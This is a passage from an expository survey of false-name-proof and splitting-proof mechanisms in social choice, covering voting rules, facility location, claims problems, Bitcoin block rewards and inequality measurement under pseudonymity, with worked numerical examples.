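The rule does badly even when everyone agrees. An alternative that every voter ranks first wins only if the draw includes it, which happens with probability 2/m when there are m alternatives. With ten alternatives, it wins one time in five. A single opposing ballot can make the outcome worse. If 99 voters rank a, b, c and one ranks c, b, a, the ballots disagree about every pair, so each alternative wins with probability one third, as if nobody had voted.

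Extra ballots don't help a voter under this rule because the outcome for any pair of alternatives depends only on whether the ballots are unanimous. Her first ballot already breaks any unanimity she dislikes, so any others could only break one she likes.

### Why so little survives

With two alternatives, a and b, the whole result follows because a duplicate ballot changes nothing, as under deterministic rules. Participation prevents a second ballot for a from lowering a's chance of winning, and false-name-proofness prevents it from raising that chance.

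The rule can therefore respond only to whether a has any supporters and whether b has any. If both do, neutrality and anonymity require each to win with probability one half. The designer's only remaining choice is the probability, from one half to one, that a unanimous favourite wins.

With more alternatives, a new ballot might copy an existing one except that it ranks y just above x where the old ballot ranks x just above y. Because the rule uses chance, a ballot benefits a voter if it raises the voter's expected value under some set of values that fits their ranking. The new ballot can't benefit the person who cast the old one or hurt the person who cast the new one. These two people disagree only about x and y, so the new ballot can only move probability from x to y. Under the rules in Conitzer's theorem, it does so only if no earlier ballot ranked y above x, and the amount moved is the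 same for every pair.

Random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and selects that voter's first choice, is a natural alternative that the theorem excludes. Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, describe it as a well-known strategy-proof rule. An option's chance of winning equals its share of first choices, so if 99 of 100 voters put *a* first, *a* wins 99% of the time. But a voter who casts ten ballots has ten chances in the draw.

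Conitzer's conditions imply truthfulness without explicitly requiring it. A voter who has cast a sincere ballot can't gain by adding an insincere one. If she has already cast an insincere ballot, she can't lose by adding a sincere one, because participation applies to the sincere ballot regardless of who cast the other. A sincere ballot alone is therefore at least as good for her as an insincere ballot alone.

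### Rules without chance

Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that, when voters may have any preferences, no deterministic rule can be neutral and satisfy both participation and the weak form of false-name-proofness, which rules out gains only from repeating one's own ballot. Their proof uses their earlier result that such a rule must be anonymous. Anonymity and neutrality conflict when, for example, three voters rank the alternatives a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same three ballots, so a rule with both properties would have to choose a winner whose name stays the same, but all three names change.

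Giving up neutrality, as real elections do when they settle ties by arbitrary conventions, doesn't help much under the strong form of false-name-proofness. According to Nehama, Todo and Yokoo (2018), in *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs*, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the classic result on truthful voting, leaves only rules that follow one predetermined voter and rules that exclude all but two outcomes in advance. An anonymous rule can't follow a predetermined voter, so only the second kind remains.

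Bonifacio and Fioravanti's conclusion that only constant rules are strongly false-name-proof is slightly too strong, because it overlooks rules with two possible outcomes. One example is the rule "choose b if every ballot ranks b above a, and otherwise choose a". A single opponent of b can keep a as the outcome no matter how many extra ballots others cast, so nobody gains from a second ballot.

These results assume that ballots are free and that a voter can cast as many as she likes. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) drops the first assumption, and *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* drops the second. Another approach is to study decisions in which the organiser already knows something about the shape of people's preferences.

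### Choosing a point on a line

Suppose voters must choose a tax rate, a room temperature or a place for a bus stop on a long street. Each voter has an ideal point, called her peak, and likes an option less the further it lies from her peak on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

The usual rule for these decisions is to choose the median peak. Chan and colleagues explain that this rule is strategy-proof because a voter can move the median only by reporting a peak on the other side of it, which moves it further from her own peak. The median also minimizes the total distance between the voters' peaks and the outcome.

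The median rule is not false-name-proof. With peaks at 2, 6 and 9, the median is 6. If the voter at 2 casts three ballots, the peaks become 2, 2, 2, 6 and 9, and the median becomes 2.

Todo and colleagues found every false-name-proof rule for this setting that is also anonymous and Pareto efficient. In each one, the organiser fixes a point before the vote, which later papers call the target. If the target lies between the lowest and highest reported peaks, the target wins. Otherwise, the peak nearest to the target wins. With a target of 5, peaks of 2, 6 and 9 give 5, and peaks of 6, 8 and 9 give 6.

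In the first case, the voter at 2 has already pulled the result from 6 to 5 by voting once, and no ballot can pull it past the target. In the second case, the voter at 9 wants a higher result, but an extra ballot either changes nothing or moves the result closer to the target, which is the wrong direction for her.

The same rule can be written as the median of the n ballots cast and n − 1 imaginary ballots placed at the target. Moulin showed in 1980 that every strategy-proof, anonymous and Pareto efficient rule on a line is a median of this kind, except that the organiser may place the imaginary ballots anywhere, and may place them differently for each n. The ordinary median places about half of them at each far end of the line. Todo and colleagues prove that such a rule is false-name-proof only if all the imaginary ballots are at one point, and that point is the same whatever the turnout.

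Some placements of imaginary ballots let a voter gain by voting twice. Suppose the organiser places one imaginary ballot at 5 when two people vote, and two imaginary ballots at 5 and 20 when three people vote. If the real peaks are 7 and 9 and each voter votes once, the outcome is the median of 5, 7 and 9, which is 7. If the voter at 9 votes twice, the outcome is the median of 5, 7, 9, 9 and 20, which is 9, her preferred outcome.

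The target works like a status quo. Suppose the current tax rate of 20% is the target. If even one voter wants a lower rate and another wants a higher one, the rate stays at 20%. If everybody wants an increase, the rate rises by the smallest increase anyone asked for. In a large and varied electorate, the target will nearly always win, so whoever sets it has most of the power.

### The price of a target

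Todo and colleagues measure how far the outcome falls short of the best one by comparing its total distance from the voters with the smallest total possible. Suppose one voter is at 0, 99 are at 1, and the target is 0. The rule chooses 0, and the total distance is 99. The median rule would choose 1, with a total distance of 1.

No other deterministic false-name-proof rule can avoid losses of this order. Suppose there is one voter at 0 and one at 1. The outcome is at least half a unit from one of them, say the voter at 0. Now take n − 1 voters at 0 and one at 1. The outcome must still be at least half a unit from 0, because otherwise the voter at 0 in the first electorate could have gained by casting n − 2 extra ballots at 0. The total distance is therefore at least (n − 1)/2, while the best possible total is 1.

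The result is much better if the organiser wants to minimise the distance from the outcome to the furthest voter. A rule that always chooses the leftmost peak, which is a target rule with the target at the far left, keeps this distance to at most twice the smallest possible. No deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee a smaller ratio, even if every voter has only one ballot.

Choosing the outcome at random helps a little. Procaccia and Tennenholtz had proposed a rule that chooses the leftmost and rightmost peaks with probability one quarter each and the midpoint between them with probability one half. Todo and colleagues show that it is false-name-proof. If the leftmost voter adds a false ballot further left, the left end moves away from her by some distance and the midpoint moves by half that distance. The midpoint is chosen twice as often as the left end, so her expected distance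 from the outcome cannot fall. The rule reduces the factor for the furthest voter from 2 to 1.5, which is again the best possible for a strategy-proof rule. But with one voter at 0 and 99 at 1, the expected total distance is still 50.

For anonymous and Pareto efficient rules on a line, false-name-proofness also coincides with population monotonicity. Each newcomer can only move the outcome towards the target, so nobody already present gains from an arrival. Bu has studied the link in social choice more generally. False-name-proof rules of this kind also prevent any group from misreporting so that all its members gain. The median has this property too, but it is not false-name-proof.

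If the organiser gives up Pareto efficiency, she can also set a lower and an upper limit on the outcome. If she sets both limits at the target, the ballots have no effect.

### Choosing a set of objects

Some groups can choose any number of items from a list, such as applicants to admit or features to put in a program. A voter has separable preferences if each item is either good or bad for her, so that adding a good item to any set improves the set and adding a bad one makes it worse. A natural rule for such choices is voting by quota, which accepts each item that gets at least a certain number of votes.

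Bonifacio and Fioravanti start from a theorem by Fioravanti and Massó about rules that are strategy-proof, satisfy the weak form of false-name-proofness and can produce every possible set of items. Under any such rule, the quota for each item is either one vote or the votes of everybody.

A case with three voters shows why nothing in between works. Suppose an item needs two votes out of three.

Suppose three voters decide whether to accept an item, and the rule requires two votes in favor. If one voter supports the item and two oppose it, the rule rejects it. The supporter can repeat her ballot, which makes the count two for and two against, so a false-name-proof rule must reject the item at that count. If two voters support the item and one opposes it, the rule accepts it. The opponent can produce the same two-to-two count by repeating her ballot, so the rule must also accept the item at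 that count. No quota for four ballots can do both. The same argument rules out every quota between one vote and unanimity, for any number of voters.

A library might use one extreme and buy any book that one member requests, while a club might use the other and admit only applicants to whom no member objects. A second account adds no power in either case, because the first already has the most that the rule can give. But these rules also give that power to a stranger who registers only once. False-name-proofness prevents participants from gaining influence through extra accounts, but it does not determine who should have influence.

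Separability is a strong assumption. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a member of a hiring committee who would gladly appoint either Borda or Condorcet but thinks that appointing both would cause chaos in the department. If voters can have such preferences, no rule satisfies both participation and weak false-name-proofness if it can choose any set of items, treats the items alike, and uses only each voter's favourite set.

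The central case in their proof has two voters, one who wants only x and one who wants only y, each of whom would get her favourite if she voted alone. The rule treats both items and both voters alike, so the outcome can't be x alone or y alone and must be some other set. Because the rule depends only on voters' favourites, the outcome would be the same if the voter who wants x ranked that set last. She would then do better by not voting, since the outcome would be y alone.

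They also state that if voters may have even one non-separable preference in addition to the separable ones, at least one of the five conditions fails.

A rule that treats the items unequally can satisfy the weak form. The organiser lists all possible sets in a fixed order, and the winner is the earliest set on the list that is somebody's favourite. Repeating a ballot changes nothing, but a voter can gain by casting a different second ballot. Suppose y comes first on the list, z second and x third. One voter wants z, and another prefers x, then y, then z. The rule chooses z. If the second voter adds a ballot for y, the rule chooses y, which she prefers to z. The weak form therefore gives little protection against voters who vary their false ballots.

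### Networks of options

Some choices fit neither a line nor a list of items, so researchers represent them as networks. Each point is an option, and each voter prefers options that are fewer steps from her ideal. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo had already extended the target rule to trees, which are networks without loops. Under this rule, the organiser fixes a point, and the Pareto efficient option nearest to it wins.

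Todo, Okada and Yokoo (2019), in *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures*, asked which other networks have a deterministic rule that is both false-name-proof and Pareto efficient. When the options form a loop, such a rule exists if and only if there are at most five of them. Suppose each member of a group prefers dates closer to her ideal and counts Sunday as next to Monday. The group could use such a rule to choose one of the four seasons for an annual meeting, but not to choose one of the seven days of the week for a weekly meeting.

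For grids, such a rule exists only if the grid is a ladder, with two options on one side and any number on the other. For example, when a committee grades a proposal on two criteria, the possible outcomes form a grid. Such a rule exists if one criterion is pass or fail, but not if both have three grades.

They also studied facilities that everyone wants to be far from, such as a waste site. The answers for trees and loops are the same, and the general question for grids was still open when they wrote. They showed that in all these settings, an organiser can replace any false-name-proof and efficient rule with one that depends only on which options received votes, not how many, without making any participant better or worse off.

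Nehama and colleagues give one method that covers trees, ladders, loops of up to four options and many other networks. The organiser puts the options in a suitable order in advance, and the rule picks the first one that is Pareto efficient given the ballots. In the simplest case, all options are equally far from one another, so each voter cares only about whether her own favourite wins. The rule then picks the earliest option on the list that anyone voted for. A voter whose favourite loses can't make it win by casting more ballots, because they don't remove the ballot for the earlier option. The method also resists groups who coordinate to abstain, lie or vote several times. Nehama and colleagues acknowledge that for most of these networks the outcome may be extremely far from almost every voter.

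### Paying for influence

Charging voters for changing the outcome does not make it safe to count support, because a voter can avoid the charge by using several accounts. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which applies to votes as well as auctions, charges voters this way and chooses the option with the greatest total value to them. If three voters' preferred locations for a bus stop on a street from 0 to 10 are 2, 6 and 9, the mechanism puts the stop at the median, 6, and nobody pays. If the voter at 2 opens three accounts, the stop moves to 2, and still nobody pays, because no single account changes the outcome.

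Lesca, Todo and Yokoo (2014), in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice*, prove that a rule that always maximises total value can't be false-name-proof and also ensure that nobody loses by taking part, whatever payments it uses. The theorem applies whenever the same range of preferences is possible for every account and at least two options could each be a voter's clear favourite.

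Suppose there are two options, x and y, and each voter values her favourite at 1 and the other at 0. A supporter of the winning option who faces a charge can create so many fake supporters that no single account affects the result. No one would pay to vote with such an account when staying away gives the same result, so the organiser can't charge any of them, and the supporter wins without paying.

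A losing supporter of y could open enough accounts to make y win, so the organiser has to pay her at least 1 to accept losing. In a strategy-proof scheme, her payment can't depend on her own report unless the report changes the outcome. So when x has a comfortable majority, each supporter of x must also receive at least 1. Any of them can then open more accounts and collect at least 1 for each, and no fixed payment to a voter with one account is large enough to prevent this.

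Lesca and colleagues therefore consider groups whose members must take part. Their example is a community of developers deciding on a new feature for open-source software such as Linux. A developer has to live with the decision and may be tempted to open dummy accounts to support a feature that means less work for him. This case is narrow because an organiser who can oblige people to take part often knows who they are, and so has less reason to worry about false names.

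Two proposed payment schemes both choose the option with the greatest total value. Under the shortfall scheme, each account pays the total that all the other accounts lose by not getting their favourite option. Under the stake scheme, each account pays the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment plus the largest stake that any other account has in the decision. An account's stake is the difference between the value it places on its best option and the value it places on its worst.

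On the street with peaks at 2, 6 and 9, if each unit of distance costs a voter 1, the voter at 2 fares as follows:

| | One account | Three accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Bus stop | 6 | 2 |
| Her distance from the stop | 4 | 0 |
| Payment under the shortfall scheme | 3 | 33 |
| Payment under the stake scheme | 9 | 27 |

With one account, her total cost is 7 under the shortfall scheme and 13 under the stake scheme. False names would raise it to 33 and 27, respectively, so she votes once. If she could abstain, the stop would still be at 6 and she would pay nothing, which is why the schemes need compulsory participation.

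The shortfall scheme is cheaper for her here, and it charges nobody when all the voters agree. But its charges can grow with the number of voters, up to the largest stake multiplied by the number of other participants. Under the stake scheme, taking part never leaves a voter worse off by more than the largest stake, though she may have to pay even when everyone agrees.

Both schemes maximise total value only if the payments don't count. In the example, the median stop leaves the three voters a total distance of 7, but they also pay a total of 14 under the shortfall scheme or 26 under the stake scheme. A target rule with the target at 5 would leave them a total distance of 8 and charge them nothing. The organiser could spend the money on something useful, but returning it in equal shares to every account would make extra accounts cheaper again.

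## Dividing by claims, which can be split but not multiplied

When an organiser counts ballots, a voter can gain weight by voting under several names. Some institutions instead count something verifiable that each identity must hold, such as a debt, a shareholding or computing power. A creditor can split a debt of 60 between two names, but the entries still add up to 60. This limits what false names can do, although some rules still reward them.

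The standard setting is a claims problem, in which an organiser divides a sum that is too small to pay every claim in full. Suppose a bankrupt firm leaves 100 and owes 60 each to two creditors, Ben and Carla. Economists mostly compare three rules:

- Equal awards pays every creditor the same amount, except that nobody receives more than their claim.
- Equal losses makes every creditor lose the same amount, except that nobody's award falls below zero.
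- Proportional division pays every creditor the same fraction of their claim.

All three rules give Ben and Carla 50 each. Carla then transfers half of her claim to a subsidiary, so the list shows claims of 60, 30 and 30.

| Rule | Ben | Each of Carla's two claims | Carla in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Equal losses | 53.3 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| Proportional division | 50 | 25 | 50 |

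Under equal awards, Carla now recovers her whole debt at Ben's expense. Under equal losses, the shortfall of 20 falls equally on three claims, and she holds two of them, so splitting costs her 3.3. Two real creditors with claims of 30 each would therefore gain 3.3 between them under this rule by presenting a single claim of 60. Equal awards is merging-proof but not splitting-proof, equal losses is splitting-proof but not merging-proof, and only proportional division is both.

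All three rules would fail if creditors could overstate what the firm owes them, so someone must still verify the claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to truthful reporting in bankruptcy problems because it seems to contradict the most basic property of a division rule, that higher claims receive higher shares.

### Rules that withstand one manipulation

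Sometimes claimants can only split their claims or only merge them. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) gives the example of banks, which can divide a claim among their subsidiaries. A married couple can often file one tax return instead of two, but a single taxpayer can't file as a couple. An organiser who knows which manipulation to expect can choose a rule that withstands it.

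Under some rules, creditors can gain by splitting claims when the estate is small and by merging them when it is large. The Talmud rule, studied by Aumann and Maschler, applies equal awards to half of each claim as long as the estate is at most half of the total claims. Above that point it applies equal losses, and nobody loses more than half of their claim. In an example from de Frutos, the claims are 100, 200, 300 and 400. If the estate is 400, the largest creditor receives 125, but she receives 175 if she splits her claim into two claims of 200. If the estate is 700, the two smallest creditors receive 50 and 116.7, but they receive 200 together if they merge. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* describes a family of rules with this pattern. Each rule has a parameter and is merging-proof when the estate's share of total claims is below that parameter and splitting-proof when the share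 is above it.

Most familiar rules have a single setting that the organiser adjusts until the awards use up the estate. The setting is a cap for equal awards, a deduction for equal losses, and a rate for proportional division. A simple test for these rules is to hold the setting fixed and compare the award for one claim of 60 with the awards for two claims of 30.

A rule is splitting-proof if, at every setting, a claim of any size receives at least as much as its parts would receive together. If Carla splits her claim, her two claims together receive no more at the old setting than her single claim did. The organiser raises the setting to distribute any money left over, which cannot reduce Ben's award, so Carla ends up with no more than before. By the same reasoning in reverse, a rule is merging-proof if the parts together always receive at least as much as the single claim.

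Ju (2003) proved in *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems* that this test is exact for rules that satisfy three standard conditions. The rule must give equal awards to creditors with equal claims, change awards only slightly when the problem changes slightly, and be consistent. A rule is consistent if, when some creditors take their awards and leave, applying it again to the remaining creditors and money gives them the same awards as before. Ju also showed that checking manipulations involving two claims at a time is enough.

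A rule is splitting-proof if the award is a convex function of the claim, meaning that each extra unit of claim adds at least as much as the last. Convexity isn't necessary, because an award that rises in regular steps can pass Ju's test without being convex. De Frutos, however, had stated that a rule is splitting-proof exactly when the award is convex and merging-proof exactly when it is concave.

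Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar show in *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules* that equal awards is the only rule that satisfies a stronger form of merging-proofness and one further axiom. An analogous result uses immunity to splitting to single out equal losses. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) finds the same divide in a family of rules indexed by θ. The symmetric rules in this family are merging-proof when θ ≤ 0 and splitting-proof when θ ≥ 0, and only the rule at θ = 0 is both.

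### Why only proportional division withstands both

In 1982, O'Neill introduced the requirement that claimants should never gain by merging or splitting their claims. He showed that proportional division is the only rule that meets this requirement, provided that the rule also treats equal claims equally, is continuous and is unaffected by people with no claim. Chun later showed that the last condition was unnecessary, and de Frutos removed the other two.

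If splitting a claim never changes a creditor's total, the rule can't favour some names over others, even if nobody requires equal treatment. De Frutos mentions a rule that gives the whole estate to the creditor with the lowest number. Creditor 3 can transfer half of her claim to a new creditor 1 and take everything. More generally, suppose Ben claims 20 under name 1 in one case and Carla claims 20 under name 2 in another, with the other creditors merged into a single claim of 100 in both. Each could split the claim into 10 under name 1 and 10 under name 2, which would produce the same list of claims. Since splitting doesn't change their totals, Ben and Carla must have started with the same award.

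The rest of the argument depends on additivity. Suppose the estate is 100 and the claims total 120. A creditor's award can depend only on her own claim, because everybody else could merge into one claim without changing their joint total, and so without changing hers. Let w(x) be the award for a claim of x. If two creditors with claims x and y merge while a third holds the rest, their total must not change, so

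w(x) + w(y) = w(x + y).

A creditor who held all 120 would receive the whole estate, so w(120) = 100. Since 120 is twelve claims of 10, each claim of 10 receives 100/12, or about 8.3. A claim of 50 is five of these, so it receives about 41.7, its proportional share. The same calculation works for any claim that is a fraction of the total.

Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022) showed in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* that, when all claims are positive rational numbers, proportional division is the only rule that withstands both merging and splitting, even if claimants may merge only when they are identical and may split only into identical parts. The result extends to all claims if the rule must also be continuous, or if it must never give a larger claim less than a smaller one.

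A condition of this kind is needed because some additive functions are not proportional. They are proportional on fractions, but their other values have no upper or lower limit on any interval. Requiring that no creditor ever pays in excludes these functions. A larger claim equals a smaller one plus a remainder, and the remainder receives at least zero, so awards never fall as claims rise. Every claim lies between fractions of the total that are as close to it as we like, and its award lies between theirs, so it must be proportional too.

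Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, weakened this condition further. They require only that some participant's award has an upper or a lower limit over some range of claims. They also need the following:

- The rule must pay out the whole estate. A rule that pays nobody anything is immune to splitting and merging.
- At least three names must be possible. If only two could ever exist, two creditors would have no third name to split into, and any division between them would be safe.
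- The money must be divisible. If awards have to be whole units, no rule works.

When there are several kinds of claim, the estate is divided proportionally within each kind, and the designer can choose how much weight each kind receives. For example, Ju and colleagues show that if bonds have priority over shares, the estate must first go to bondholders in proportion to their bonds, and any remainder to shareholders in proportion to their shares.

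The same additivity appears in contests that pay for each improvement on the record. Suppose the record is 70 and you can reach 80. If every new record earns a fixed prize, you can submit 75 and then 80 under two names and collect twice. If the prize is the square of the improvement, one step of 10 earns 100 while two steps of 5 earn 50 in total, so contestants gain by pooling their progress. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) proves that, when payment depends only on where each step starts and ends, a rule prevents gains from both splitting and pooling exactly when every point on the scale has a fixed value and each step pays the difference between the values at its two ends. If steps of equal length must earn equal pay, the rule must pay a fixed rate per unit of progress.

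### Where the result stops

Creditors can gain under equal awards by moving claims between existing names, without creating new ones. In an example from Ju and colleagues, the estate is 6 and the claims are 1, 3 and 3. Equal awards pays 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone receives 2. The first two creditors together receive 4 instead of 3.5. This contradicts a remark by de Frutos that egalitarian rules of this type withstand such transfers. Dividing the estate equally regardless of claims does withstand them, since claims have no effect, but it rewards creating new names.

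A guaranteed minimum for small creditors brings back the incentive to split. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) studies rules that first pay every creditor a fixed minimum, or their full claim if it is smaller, and then divide the rest in proportion to the unpaid claims. These rules withstand transfers among creditors whose claims exceed the minimum, but a creditor can still gain by splitting a claim across new names. With a minimum of 20, Ben and Carla each receive 50 when each uses one name. If Carla splits her claim into 30 and 30, she collects the minimum twice and ends up with 53.3.

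Proportional division is safe partly because there is only one good to divide. In a market with several goods, the way people group their holdings can change prices. Thomson (2012), in *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation*, shows that competitive markets can reward traders who merge their holdings, split them with an outsider or keep one partner out of the market. In his example of the last case, two partners each start with 100 units of each of two goods, and a third trader has 140 of each. If all three trade, each partner sells 40 units of the first good and buys 40 of the second, so together they finish with 120 of the first and 280 of the second. If one partner stays out, the first good becomes scarcer and its relative price doubles. The other partner finishes with 57.5 and 185. Adding the absent partner's 100 of each gives the pair 157.5 and 285, more of both goods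 than if both had traded.

Firms that owe money as well as claim it create another difficulty. Calleja Cortés and Llerena Garrés (2026), in *Merging-splitting-proofness in financial systems*, find that splitting-proofness conflicts with two basic principles of company finance: firms pay their debts before paying their owners, and owners are not liable for a firm's unpaid debts. The conflict could arise, for example, if a firm could put its assets in one company and its debts in another. Its owners would then keep the assets, and its creditors would have claims only on an empty company.

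### Block rewards

Bitcoin miners also divide a fixed sum according to a measurable resource. Under proof of work, miners use computers to guess solutions to a puzzle, and the first to find one adds the next block of transactions and collects the reward. A miner's chance of winning equals her share of the total guessing power. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) asked what other rules are possible and what distinguishes this one.

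They assume that miners never have to pay, and set out four main axioms. The rule must be symmetric, and it must pay out the whole reward, which they call strong budget balance. It must also be Sybil-proof, meaning that a miner can't gain by splitting its power among several identities, and collusion-proof, meaning that miners can't gain by pooling their power. The weakest version of collusion-proofness covers only pools that share rewards in proportion to the power each member contributes, and requires that at least one member of any such pool doesn't gain.

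The designer could give each miner a weight based on her power and divide the reward in proportion to the weights. Suppose two miners each have power 4. They share the reward equally whether the weight is power itself, its square or its square root. If one of them splits into four accounts with power 1 each, her total weight under the square-root rule rises from 2 to 4 while her rival's stays at 2, so she gets two thirds of the reward.

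| Weight | Share of a miner who splits into four, previously 1/2 | Joint share of two out of three equal miners who merge, previously 2/3 | Axiom broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1/2 | 2/3 | None |
| Square of power | 1/5 | 4/5 | Collusion-proofness, even in its weakest version |
| Square root of power | 2/3 | 0.59 | Sybil-proofness |

If weight is a concave function of power, such as the square root, each extra unit of power adds less weight than the last, so a miner does better by splitting its power among several names. Under a convex function such as the square, each extra unit adds more, and miners do better by combining. A designer who wants to favour small miners would choose a concave weight, but the benefit goes to anyone who can look like many small miners. Quadratic voting has the same problem, because influence grows with the square root of what a voter spends.

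Chen and colleagues prove that the proportional rule is the only one that satisfies all four axioms, even with the weakest version of collusion-proofness. The proof starts with a list in which every miner has power 1. Symmetry gives them equal rewards, so if there are eight miners, each receives 1/8. If one miner with power 4 replaces four of them, she must receive exactly 4/8. If she received more, the original four would have gained by pooling, and if she received less, she would gain by splitting into four. Replacing further groups in the same way covers every possible list.

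If the designer may withhold part of the reward, more rules qualify. The total payout can grow with the total power of all miners, provided that each miner still gets a proportional share of it. It must never shrink as total power rises, because a lone miner could then gain by switching off some of her machines. Ruling out all other rules requires a slightly stronger version of collusion-proofness, which also forbids pools in which some members gain and none lose. Otherwise, the designer could, for example, pay a miner who holds more than half of the power her proportional share and pay everyone else nothing.

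These results assume that miners care only about their average reward. Real miners also want a steady income, and a small miner might wait twenty years for her first block, so they join pools that share rewards. The largest pool held about a fifth of all Bitcoin mining power when Chen and colleagues wrote. They prove that if miners dislike risk and the whole reward goes to one winner, no symmetric rule that ever pays anything can be both Sybil-proof and collusion-proof.

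Suppose two miners with equal power each have a 10% chance of winning. Sybil-proofness requires that a single miner with their combined power have at least a 20% chance, since otherwise she would gain by splitting her power between two identities. Risk-averse miners therefore prefer to pool, because each then receives half the reward at least 20% of the time instead of the whole reward 10% of the time.

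The protocol could avoid this difficulty by dividing each reward among miners instead of drawing a winner. It could collect many solutions to an easier puzzle, use them to estimate each miner's power and pay everyone a proportional share, as pools now do outside the protocol. The same method could implement almost any rule, including the square and square-root rules, at least approximately. The technology therefore did not force Bitcoin's designers to reward power proportionally, although the theorem shows that other rules would give miners a reason to split or pool their power.

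### When the number of people stops mattering

Under proportional division, one creditor with a claim of 600 receives the same as 600 creditors with claims of 1 receive together. Some economists have stated this as a requirement called equal treatment of equal groups, which says that any two groups with the same total claims receive the same total award, however many members each has. Ju and colleagues show that proportional division is again the only rule that satisfies this requirement together with consistency and a few basic conditions, provided that at least six people could take part.

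Some people see proportional division as neutral because nobody has to prove who they are, every unit of debt earns the same return, and how people organise their holdings doesn't matter. Others see it as rule by wealth, since a person's weight depends only on what they own. The neutral view is more persuasive for debts, where each unit of a claim represents money that somebody lent. It is less persuasive for votes or control over an institution, because a decision can affect people regardless of how much they own.

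Proportional division isn't obviously the fairest rule, even for debts. Aumann and Maschler argued that if the estate is no larger than the smallest claim, equal division makes sense, because the part of a claim that exceeds the whole estate is irrelevant. With an estate of 60 and claims of 100 and 300, equal division gives each creditor 30, while proportional division gives them 15 and 45. But if the larger creditor can pose as three creditors with claims of 100 each, equal division also gives her 45. With thirty claims of 10, she would get more than 58. The smaller creditor then has to split too, and if both divide their claims into pieces of 10, the result is proportional again. The theorems show that an organiser can't carry out Aumann and Maschler's proposal without knowing which claims belong to the same person, but they don't show that the proposal is unfair.

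### Measuring inequality without knowing who owns what

An authority could first divide by a proportional rule and then correct the result by taxing the rich and paying the poor, but it would need to know how unequal people are. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* shows that it may be impossible to know this when people can hold wealth under several names.

Yaish, Chemaya, Cong and Malkhi call a measure of inequality Sybil-proof if its value doesn't change when people spread their wealth across more accounts. They prove that no such measure satisfies the transfer principle, a central requirement for inequality measures. Under this principle, moving money from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, as long as the richer person stays at least as rich as the other. Suppose one person owns everything. She could hold half her wealth in each of two accounts, or 90% in one and 10%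 in the other. A Sybil-proof measure must give both distributions the same value because she could have produced either, but the transfer principle requires the second to count as more unequal.

An inequality measure can't be Sybil-proof even if we require only that it be zero when everybody has the same wealth and nonzero otherwise. The only Sybil-proof measures are those that depend on total wealth alone. If such a measure must also be independent of the unit of currency, it has the same value for every society.

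The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything. False names can raise or lower it. If two people have 10 each and one of them divides hers into accounts of 9 and 1, the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.3, although each person still has 10. If one person has 18 and another has 2, and the richer one spreads her wealth over nine accounts of 2, it falls from 0.4 to 0, because an observer sees ten equally wealthy people.

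A Gini coefficient for Bitcoin is only reliable if accounts correspond to people, but bitcoin.org advises users to create a new address for every payment they receive. Commentators have nevertheless cited a coefficient of 0.88 as evidence that Bitcoin is more unequal than any country. The same problem arises outside digital currencies, since rich people can hold assets through shell companies and trusts.

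The theorem requires a measure to give exactly the same value however many false accounts people create. A measure that doesn't meet this requirement might still be useful if few people create false accounts, or if an observer could limit how far those accounts distort the result. Yaish and colleagues suggest both ideas for future work, but note that the information required is hard to obtain in practice.

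Redistribution can fail even if the authority doesn't try to measure inequality. Ju and colleagues show that, under a few basic conditions that include handing back all the money collected, the only schemes that prevent groups from gaining by moving income among their members combine a flat tax with fixed payments to individuals. These payments can differ from person to person but can't depend on how the group divides its income. This result assumes a fixed list of people. If new accounts can join, suppose one person earns 90 and another earns 30. The richer person could register as three people who earn 30 each. A rule that treats everyone alike would leave the four equal incomes unchanged, so she would keep 90. A splitting-proof rule must therefore leave her at least 90 when she uses one name, so it can't transfer anything to the poorer person.

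## Dividing by head when new heads can be created

Proportional division withstands splitting because a creditor's claims add up to the same total however many names she uses. Rations and slots on a shared machine, however, are often allotted per person, so anyone who can add a person to the count gains another claim.

### Real newcomers

Economists first studied growing populations without considering cheating. In *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983), Thomson held the supply constant and let the number of people vary. He proposed that if supporting an additional person requires sacrifices, everybody should contribute. This requirement, called population monotonicity, is usually stated as the condition that no one already present becomes better off when newcomers arrive and bring nothing.

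Equal division satisfies population monotonicity, since each arrival lowers every share. Thomson also wanted a principle for people whose utilities differ. He proved that only one principle satisfies population monotonicity together with four other axioms: Pareto optimality, anonymity, continuity, and independence from the units used to measure each person's utility. This principle extends Kalai and Smorodinsky's two-person solution and gives each person the same fraction of the utility they would get from having everything.

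Suppose Max's utility equals his share of the supply and Ana's equals the square root of hers, so a small share satisfies her quite well. Max gets 62% and Ana 38%, which gives each of them 62% of the utility of having everything. If a third person with Ana's tastes arrives, Max gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, which gives all three half the utility of having everything.

Some common rules fail the requirement because an existing participant can gain when another person joins. *Monotonicity and competitive equilibrium in cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2018) shows this for the division of a good whose parts different people value differently.

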